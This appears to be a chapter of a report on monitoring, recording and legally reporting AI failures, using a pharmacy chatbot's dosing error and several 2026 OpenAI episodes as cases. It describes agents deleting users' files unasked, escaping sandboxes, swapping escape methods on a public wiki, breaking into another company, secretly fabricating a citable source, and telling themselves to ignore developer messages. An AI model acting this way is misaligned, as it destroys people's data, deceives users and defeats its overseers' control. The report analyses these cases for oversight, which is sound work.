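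Newly written variants give a faster answer. For example, someone who hasn't seen the change to the monitor writes 40 wrong answers about methotrexate, using brand names, misspellings, tables and phrases like "one each morning". Each has a nearly identical counterpart that gives the correct weekly dose. If the monitor flags 31 of the wrong answers and 12 of the correct ones, it is probably reacting to the drug's name as well as the dose. A test with only wrong answers would not have revealed this. Because a person chose the variants, the results don't show how often the monitor would fail on real traffic.

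Engineers also need ordinary good answers, to check that the repair hasn't caused new false alarms. The system in *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which improves small language models in production, pairs each set of failures with cases that the model already handles correctly. The second set is 30% to 100% as large as the first. For the chain's 200 failures, that would be 60 to 200 good answers.

Such a set can reveal a badly damaged monitor but is far too small to measure a low false-alarm rate. If the monitor flags none of 200 good answers, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 370 false alarms a day at the chain's volume. The engineers should therefore also run the new version in log-only mode on a full day of live traffic and count the flags.

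Wu's monitor passed its test on four good outputs, but on its first run with live data it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The mistake would have recurred every day, so Wu fixed it before the monitor's verdicts affected anything.

Before reading the trial data, Wu also wrote down the conditions for activating the monitor. It needed to have no unfixed pattern of false alarms, to have either one confirmed catch or a clean trial, and to cost almost nothing on quiet days. In its first 12 recorded days of active use, the monitor flagged nothing. Wu reported its precision as undefined because there were no flags to divide by, and because "no false alarms" would have sounded like success.

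### Keeping the case as a regression test

For each case, the chain stores the conversation with personal details replaced by invented ones, the correct verdict, and the reason the monitor originally failed. Engineers retest all the stored cases whenever they change the monitor, its threshold or the traffic sent to it.

A test can pass for the wrong reason. Wu checked for this by switching off the rule each case was meant to test. If the monitor still flagged the case, the test didn't show that the rule worked. The monitor missed all six cases when their rules were off, so the tests were sound.

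Cases that the monitor still can't catch should go in a separate list. If engineers must get every test to pass before a release, they have a reason to leave out the hard cases. Wu keeps such a list and doesn't let misses on it block a release.

Regression tests can replace some of the rereading people do to find known faults. Wu still reads the system's output every week, but now concentrates on new kinds of failure. The reading remains necessary partly because monitors have faults too. Wu's monitor produced ten silent failures during the study, and its ordinary operation caught none of them.

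### OpenAI's replay of earlier incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a repair of this kind. The company had given some staff access to an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's evaluations hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access.

Many of OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the work and alert the user. It also turned the observed failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer.

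To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the remaining misses low-severity. It then restored limited access. It reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI gives no counts. "Considerably more" could mean an improvement from 2 catches in 20 to either 8 or 19. The company had also built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay is closer to a regression test than to a test on new failures.

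OpenAI notes that the model might not attempt the same action again in a replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. If it behaves well, the monitor has nothing to catch. Running the old and new monitors on saved records of the original sessions would have compared them on identical actions, but couldn't have shown what the model would do after the monitor stepped in.

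OpenAI's judgement of severity matters a lot here, and some of its examples are debatable. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A rule based on the worst plausible harm, like the pharmacy chain's, might have rated the second case higher.

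OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the cases, rated the misses and decided that the result was good enough. An Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, objects that the company certified its own safeguards on July 20. The post also objects that these safeguards were off during the evaluation OpenAI described the next day, when it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The objection is mainly about coverage, since even an excellent result in the replay would have made no difference to an evaluation run without the monitor.

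In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". He has a point, since a monitor repaired after each incident may still miss the next kind of failure. But OpenAI also retrained the model, and it says that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. It published no figures for this, so outsiders can't tell how far the improvement extends beyond the incidents OpenAI had already seen.

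The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often. OpenAI says this hasn't weakened the safeguards. Repeating the replay, with counts, after each round of tuning would test that claim.

### How much detectors have improved in published tests

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure how much a detector improves when engineers use real-world failures to repair it. The closest ones don't use reports from ordinary users.

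*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a robotics paper, sorts failures in deployment logs into types and gives the list of types to a monitor meant to predict failures. Adding the list raised the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54.1% to 71.4% on videos of car crashes and from 67.4% to 77.2% on indoor robot navigation.

The gains were smaller on data unlike the original logs, at 8.3 points for the crashes and 9.5 for navigation. A conventional detector scored 78.8% on familiar navigation data, slightly better than the new monitor, but only 22.4% on unfamiliar data, where the new monitor scored 50.0%. Testing only on familiar data would have made the conventional detector look like the better choice. The study presents these tests as a proof of concept, and they provide little evidence about chat assistants.

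*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) is closer to the chain's problem, because it repairs safety classifiers using newly labelled examples. Each attempt used 300 labels, and the procedure could make up to four attempts before escalating the case. It checked each repair on another 300 held-out labelled examples. In a series of 100 trials, it accepted 79 repairs. Recall rose in 44 of these, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.39 percentage points. The share of harmless material wrongly blocked never rose by as much as one point. Classifiers that started with lower recall were harder to repair.

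These gains are modest. A change of 1.39 points in recall is at most four cases in a test set of 300. If the pharmacy chain's monitor read everything and improved by the same amount, it would catch about 17 more of the month's 1,200 failures. A test on 60 later reports couldn't distinguish that gain from chance.

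## Entering a confirmed failure in an incident database

The pharmacy chain has confirmed the methotrexate error and repaired its monitor, but other companies that run medical assistants don't know about it. They could learn of it from a public incident database.

The AI Incident Database records only publicly documented events, so the chain can't submit its internal case file. Someone, such as the chain, a journalist or a court, first has to publish an account, which anyone can then submit.

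### From submission to incident

In this database, a "report" is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a social media post, rather than a customer's complaint. An "incident" is the editors' short account of one event, with a number, title, date and description. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors file the document first and then decide which incident it supports.

The editor searches by system, company, place and distinctive phrases to check whether the event is already in the database. If the chain publishes its account in June, a newspaper covers the story in July, and the customer sues the following year, all three documents belong to one incident. If the assistant later gives another customer the wrong dose for much the same reason, that is a new incident and a "variant" of the old one. An editor who can't tell whether two documents describe the same event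 keeps the new document and asks for editorial review.

For a new incident, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system doesn't have to be the only cause. If the label on the customer's tablets had also said "daily", this question would be much harder to answer.

Because the database's definition covers "alleged" harm, editors add words like "reportedly" to a title where the evidence calls for them. These words are only a rough guide to how strong the evidence is. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed two cases of police officers using a licence-plate reader system to track women. One title included "reportedly" although the document beside it announced a guilty plea, and the other had no such word although its document described only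 an arrest. The editors may have had good reasons for both choices, but the incident has no separate field for confirmation. A reader would therefore have to find the pharmacy chain's confirmation of its error in the description or the attached documents.

*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave the database's size as 6,173 reports on May 14, 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 1,460 incidents at around the same time, so each incident still had about four reports on average. By September, the newest incident was number 1697 and the newest report number 7977. These numbers are identifiers, not totals, and editors retire an incident's number when they merge it with a duplicate.

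### Uncertain dates, repeated harms and missing evidence

Some events don't fit neatly into one record. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record one incident or a separate one for each family.

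Editors use the date of the event if they can, which for the methotrexate error is the date of the conversation. Otherwise they use the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a legal filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort. Researchers studying trends need to know which kind of date each record has, because a publication date may be years late.

Variants help with repeated harms, but only when the sources describe each event separately. One incident in the database concerns a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes. Paeth and colleagues explain that documents about such investigations often group crashes without the details an editor needs to separate them. Harms to society are even harder to record. For example, the database includes an allegation that YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately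 to people who already doubted the result, but it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed.

Evidence can be missing because outsiders can't see it or because it no longer exists. The pharmacy chain could publish its system prompt, but if it has deleted the conversation, a reporting law can't recover it.

Researchers add further labels to incidents using taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and record their reasons. For the methotrexate error, an outsider might mark "language model" as known and a gap in the training data as potential. A CSET taxonomy classifies harm as tangible, such as an injury, or intangible. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two annotators classify each incident independently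 before a peer review.

Labeling incidents is slow. When the database had just over 750 incidents, the CSET labels covered 214 of them and the other taxonomy covered 188. Language models can label far more. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to apply an MIT taxonomy to all 1,200 incidents in the database in October 2025. But no annotator can supply facts that the documents leave out. Annotators using an earlier CSET taxonomy on the AI Incident Database had to record whether each incident had caused harm or was a near miss, and they marked 44 of 100 incidents "unclear/unknown".

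### The OECD monitor, AIAAIC and AVID

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does with language models what the AI Incident Database does with editors.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Public submissions, mostly news articles | News articles that software collects |
| Threshold | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm for an incident, plausible harm for a hazard |
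| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Checking | Editors compare the record with its sources | Models check that the articles support the label |
| Classification | Several taxonomies, each covering some incidents | Labels for harm, severity, industry and people affected |
| Later news | Editors can add it at any time | The software adds articles for four days |
| Size, first half of 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

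The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. About 1,000 of these events concern AI. According to the OECD, a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled as hazards. Another model writes the summary and fills in the other fields from three articles, which the software chooses by outlet ranking.

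The OECD doesn't independently verify what the articles say. This makes the monitor fast and broad, but it can repeat mistakes in the articles and introduce new ones. The methotrexate error would appear in it only if journalists wrote about the case.

AIAAIC, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository, also accepts public submissions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or potentially causes harm. That would include the methotrexate near miss once it was public, but "sudden" poorly describes an algorithm that has treated people unfairly for years unnoticed.

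AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, was inspired by the CVE programme and collects weaknesses in AI systems. It therefore suits flaws found before they hurt anybody, as when a researcher discovers that certain prompts can make the pharmacy assistant double doses. If a patient later took a double dose, that event would belong in an incident database, though the flaw itself would still belong in AVID.

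### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, introduced three models, with Sol as the flagship. Within a week, three developers publicly complained that Sol had deleted their data while working as a coding agent. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes their accounts.

| Developer | What he reported | Supporting detail |
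|---|---|---|
| Joey Kudish | The agent finished his task, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and deleted files from his home directory | He says the agent gave a helper agent a wrong or incomplete file path; he recovered using backups |
| Bruno Lemos | The agent damaged a live database | A screenshot in which the model wrote that it had run destructive tests by mistake |
| Matt Shumer | The agent removed nearly all the files on his Mac | A screenshot of a command that permanently deletes files; he had given the agent full access |

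The next day, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions happened most often when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The model tried to change $HOME, which stores the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

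Sottiaux's statement is much stronger evidence than the screenshots, because OpenAI had investigated and had little reason to admit to a fault that didn't exist. But the quotation doesn't identify the cases. The explanation could fit Shumer's loss and perhaps Kudish's, but not Lemos's account, in which tests emptied a database. The three developers may have run into two or three different failures.

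The OECD monitor combined all of this into a single entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. The title presents the deletions as fact, while the AI-written summary cites "multiple developers" as the source of the claim. A separate AI-written note justifying the "incident" label attributes the deletions to the model's "malfunction and misalignment" in interpreting instructions and permissions, although Ticong had written that nobody had confirmed a single flaw.

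Other details are hard to support. According to the summary, the deletions affected users "globally", and the note refers to "entire operational databases", but Ticong's article describes three people and one database. The monitor may have drawn on other articles, but the entry doesn't show which article supports which claim. Its severity field contains only "AI incident", which doesn't show how much data anyone lost. Neither the summary nor the note mentions that Shumer had given the agent full access, which anyone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know.

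The entry establishes that the press had reported the deletions and that a language model judged them to meet the OECD's definition of an incident. Its account of the event comes from those press reports. To confirm Shumer's case, an expert would need the permission settings and the session log, with the exact command and folder. For Lemos's case, she would need the database's audit log and a record of which tests the agent ran. In both cases, she would also check whether the user had approved the action and how much data could be restored from backups.

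### A model entry

A better entry would separate what anyone can observe from allegations and inferences. This one covers only Shumer's case, because the other two may have had different causes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | GPT-5.6 Sol Coding Agent Reportedly Deleted Most Files on a User's Mac |
| Event date | Unknown; press coverage by July 15, 2026 |
| Observed | A screenshot shows the agent running a command that permanently deletes files. Nobody has publicly compared it with a log. |
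| Alleged | The user says he lost almost all the files on his Mac. |
| Conditions | The user says he had turned on full access. Other settings unknown. |
| Inferred cause | The agent may have deleted the personal folder in place of a temporary one. OpenAI gave this as the most common pattern but did not publicly link it to this case. |
| How someone found the failure | The user reported it publicly. No earlier detection known. |
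| Did a monitor raise an alert? | Unknown |
| Status | Credible, unconfirmed |
| Possibly related | Two other complaints about GPT-5.6 in July 2026 |

If Shumer or OpenAI published the log, an editor could change the status to "confirmed from records" and leave the inferred cause unchanged. Someone could then confirm or reject the cause separately.

The monitor field needs more detailed answers than yes or no, such as "alert before anyone complained", "alert that staff dismissed", "monitor ran but raised no alert", "no monitor covered it" and "unknown". For the methotrexate error, the pharmacy chain could write that a monitor ran but raised no alert, and that a pharmacist recognised the mistake when the customer mentioned it. For OpenAI's warning of June 27, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the answer would be "alert that staff dismissed". Outsiders will usually have to choose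 "unknown", but if the entry displays that answer, companies can at least see what information to add.

Existing schemas mostly lack fields for how someone found the failure and whether a monitor had fired. The incident fields that Atherton and McGregor list include neither, and the OECD's entry on GPT-5.6 has no field for either. An editor could put both in the description or an optional note, but researchers couldn't easily count them there. The European Commission's reporting template asks for the date of detection, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but a date doesn't show who or what detected the failure. With fields for both, researchers could look for kinds of failure that monitors repeatedly miss.

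### Why counts are not rates

A failure must pass six filters to appear in an incident database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database's maintainers must then pick up the report and judge that it meets their definition of an incident. Suppose dramatic failures in English-speaking countries have an 80% chance of passing each filter, while quiet failures elsewhere have a 50% chance. About 26% of the dramatic failures and 1.6% of the quiet ones would reach the database. The dramatic failures would look about 17 times as common even if both kinds happened equally often.

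Coverage also depends on a small group of volunteers. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Some use translation tools to cover other languages. The database can in turn influence the press. Abraham and colleagues report that the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding such fraud on an industrial scale.

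Self-driving cars allow a rare check on how well press-reported incidents track actual ones, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. The AI Incident Database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two series, and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation. The database's series also included some events outside California and some Tesla cars under human supervision, so a perfect match was impossible. Even so, the number of press-reported incidents was a poor guide to the number of collisions.

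Duplicate entries can make incidents appear to surge. *A pragmatic classification framework* searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one event in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem. The monitor's four-day window is one likely reason for the duplicates, since an article about a lawsuit months after the event can become a new entry.

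Real harm can also increase while each use of a system becomes safer. The same paper estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many of them the chatbot responded badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, but their rate fell by almost half. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, the paper gave only a 59% probability to its conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had not.

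A model's popularity has the same effect. Suppose one coding agent deletes files in 1 of every 100,000 sessions and has 2 million sessions a week, while a rival deletes files in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and has 50,000 sessions a week. The popular agent causes 20 deletions a week and its rival causes 5. A database that captured every case would show four times as many deletions for the popular agent, even though its rate per session is a tenth of its rival's. If an editor instead combined all of an agent's deletions into one incident, as the OECD monitor did with GPT-5.6, the two agents would each have one incident.

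Incident counts also combine misuse with malfunctions. Of the five incidents on the AI Incident Database's home page in September 2026, four involved people using AI to harm others. The fifth was a malfunction in which a medical note-taking system reportedly added a false statement about drug use to a patient's record. Two of the five concerned earlier events, an attack in 2024 and an arrest in 2022, so a chart by date of entry would put them in the wrong year.

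### Finding repeats and writing tests

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses for incident records, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. Engineers can learn from a single well-documented case, but insurers need incident rates and have to find usage figures elsewhere to calculate them.

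For example, the GPT-5.6 reports suggest three tests for any coding agent, all on a disposable computer:

- Give it full access and a task that requires creating and removing a temporary folder.
- Ask it to run a project's tests while it is connected to what looks like a live database.
- Ask it to delete three named virtual machines that don't exist.

The third comes from OpenAI's own testing before the release. Ticong describes how a user approved removing three virtual machines, and the agent, unable to find them, deleted workspaces on three others without asking. In each test, the agent fails if it destroys anything outside its task. Engineers should run each test many times.

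Old records can also change the explanation for a new failure. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a copy of a post from OpenAI's developer forum, a user in Australia reported on March 7 that files had vanished from a project, the desktop and other folders. The agent had full access, as Shumer's did, but the model was GPT-5.4. Nobody has publicly verified the post, and the two failures may have had different causes. If they had the same cause, fixing GPT-5.6 alone might not be enough, because the fault could lie partly in the software around the model or in how that software grants access.

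An engineer investigating the July deletions would have had to search a forum, the press and a system card for this evidence. McGregor argues for many specialised databases that share their data. If such databases had shared a field for the type of failure, one search for "deleted files outside the task" could have returned both the March post and the July complaints.

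## Deciding whom to tell, and how soon

A public database may record a failure months after it happened, but some people need to hear about it much sooner. Once the pharmacy chain has confirmed the methotrexate error, it should warn the customers at risk within hours and tell the company that built the model the same day. It must also check whether any law requires a report to an authority. The new AI laws set short deadlines, but they cover fewer failures than most people would expect.

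### Deadlines in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The provider is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, so a chain that offers an assistant under its own brand may be a provider as well as a deployer. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and those in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

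| Serious incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are upper limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the amended text, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. In some cases it goes instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission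 that enforces some of the Act.

The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a hospital learns that its emergency triage system may have contributed to a death, but takes a week to tell the system's provider. If the hospital's awareness counts, the provider has three of its ten days left to report. Providers should therefore require their customers to pass on suspected incidents within a day. A company that relies on users' reports should also record when each one arrived, because it will have trouble arguing that it was unaware of a death a user had already reported to it.

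Confirming a failure can take longer than the deadline allows, so the law permits an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. An analyst who is still running tests on day nine can report what she knows and say what she is still checking.

Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could interfere with later analysis of the causes. Engineers should therefore save the old version, with its prompts and logs, and send the first report before they start changing one condition at a time. Switching the system off in the meantime protects users without destroying that evidence.

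The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft eight weeks later, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Under the draft, providers should use the deployer's business location if nobody knows where an incident occurred, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. This will often matter for a chatbot, whose users could be anywhere.

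Some industries already have to report incidents under other laws. For critical infrastructure covered by EU cybersecurity rules, the draft guidance would limit Article 73 reporting to violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The AI Act itself sets the same limit for medical devices. The maker of a diagnostic device might therefore report a patient's death under the medical-device rules and racial bias in the same device under the AI Act.

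### What the EU postponed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for the sensitive purposes the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products.

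The amended timetable reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed parts, so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The most natural reading is that providers have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027, although the text doesn't say so directly. A company whose system will clearly be high-risk would be wise to have its reporting process ready well before then.

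Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has 5 days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI has signed the code. The reports go to authorities, not the public.

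### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing power that went into training them. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
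- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

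A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Someone who has seen a dangerous failure can therefore report it to the state without going through the company. But the threshold is the same for the public as for developers, and few users could explain why a failure meets it. The customer who received the wrong methotrexate dose, for example, could briefly describe the conversation but couldn't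 explain why it qualified as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version covered only harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California.

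Matias and Zhang object that the RAISE Act identifies dangerous models by the money and computing power used in training. A small company can give an agent control of a customer's bank account using a cheap open model, and the law won't cover it. They would base the criteria on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also believe the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

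### One wrong dose under each law

Suppose a customer follows the assistant's advice, takes methotrexate every day and ends up in hospital. The pharmacy chain confirms that the assistant gave the advice and that it contributed to her illness. In the table, she lives in Ireland for the EU rows and in the relevant state for the American ones, and every law is fully in effect.

| Law | Does anyone have to report it? | Who would tell whom | When the clock starts | If a pharmacist had stopped her |
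|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Only if the assistant is high-risk. If it is a medical device, the device rules cover her illness instead. | The provider tells the Irish authority | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware: 15 days, or 10 if she dies | No report |
| EU, general-purpose models | Possibly, if the model has systemic risk and led to serious harm | The model's developer tells the AI Office | When the developer becomes aware: 15 days under the code | No report |
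| California, SB 53 | No. One illness is not a catastrophe, and the developer has not lost control of the model. | A frontier developer would tell the Office of Emergency Services | When the developer discovers the incident: 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No report |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | A frontier developer would tell the state | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred: 72 hours | No report |

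An AI system could therefore put a patient in hospital without any AI law requiring a report. Laws on medicines, pharmacies or data protection may still require one, so the chain also needs advice on those laws.

The last column has the same answer in every row because these laws mostly cover harm that has already occurred. The exception is SB 53's category for deceptive models, which New York's law also includes. If an AI agent secretly disabled its developer's monitoring, the developer might have to report it before anyone was harmed. A dosing error that involves no deception doesn't qualify, even if it could have killed many people.

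This makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. The assistant has the same fault whether or not the customer mentions the instruction to a pharmacist. If an authority hears only about patients whom nobody stopped from following the instruction, it will learn of the fault later than it could have.

### The wiki incident

None of these laws clearly covers what OpenAI's agents did in 2026 to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Starting on May 24, the agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They had timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and links with each other. Some also tried to predict later questions, and some shared ways to escape their isolated environments.

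A moderator of the wiki noticed in June and began deleting the posts, but backup pages appeared in their place. On June 21, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would. The editing stopped the next day. The timing suggests that OpenAI's staff had found the posts and intervened, but the company did not publicly disclose the episode for another 11 weeks. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction of the deleted pages, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the following day.

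The moderator would have had trouble proving who was responsible. The agents used more than 3,700 names. A few, such as "OpenAIResearcher", pointed to OpenAI, but anyone could have typed them. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which many companies rent.

OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, mostly as a research question. Staff described it in research papers and in the documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face intrusion went through the company's security process instead, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion the day after the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI saw the wiki as more of the misalignment it had already written about.

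This distinction had a practical drawback. OpenAI agents were exchanging escape methods on a public website about seven weeks before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had published what it knew in late June, other companies could have watched for agents using public sites to exchange messages. That might not have prevented the intrusion, but it could have helped Hugging Face work out sooner what it was dealing with.

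The Next Web points out that OpenAI was wrong to suggest that no reporting standard existed, since it had signed the EU code. But the code's categories don't clearly cover a little-used wiki filling up with agents' posts when there is no security breach or measurable harm. OpenAI was also still notifying other parties that its models had affected in less significant ways. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

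### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary process for disclosing misalignment, along with reports on six earlier cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and assign the case to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes them as follows:

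| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require telling third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed date |

Six business days are 8 to 10 calendar days, and twelve are 16 to 18. These targets are ambitious for public reports, since the EU and California allow 15 days for most confidential ones. But if the time is counted from the decision to assign a track, a case could wait much longer before that decision.

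The most serious cases are likely to go on the track with no fixed date. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident on that track. A fixed date would be hard to meet when another company holds much of the evidence. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, although security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations may delay the details. A firm deadline for the initial notice would be more useful than one for the full report, because outsiders could start protecting themselves sooner.

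According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a published report will state what happened, any harm, how someone discovered the misalignment and what OpenAI will do next. Most incident databases don't record how a problem was discovered.

Technical staff at OpenAI decide whether to publish an incident. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that employees who disagree can take a case to senior leadership. This gives employees a second chance to make their case, but the final decision still rests with people who may be embarrassed by publication.

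Users cannot enter a case directly, because an employee has to start the process. A customer's complaint that ChatGPT hid a mistake reaches the framework only if an employee reads it, suspects misalignment and flags it. OpenAI could easily have its support staff flag such complaints and give the customer a case number.

The first six reports show why OpenAI needed deadlines. In one, a model had found the answer to a question about lake sizes, but the user wanted a source. Without telling the user, the model uploaded a file to the internet that it could cite. In another, agents working on a shared workbook uploaded it to a public file-hosting service, although their instructions limited them to local files. In a third, an unreleased model summarized its own work and included instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. The company found 27 such summaries.

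OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour from the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest, an upload, to October 2025. OpenAI may have noticed it only later. The public heard about the upload 11 months after it happened and about the shared workbook five months after.

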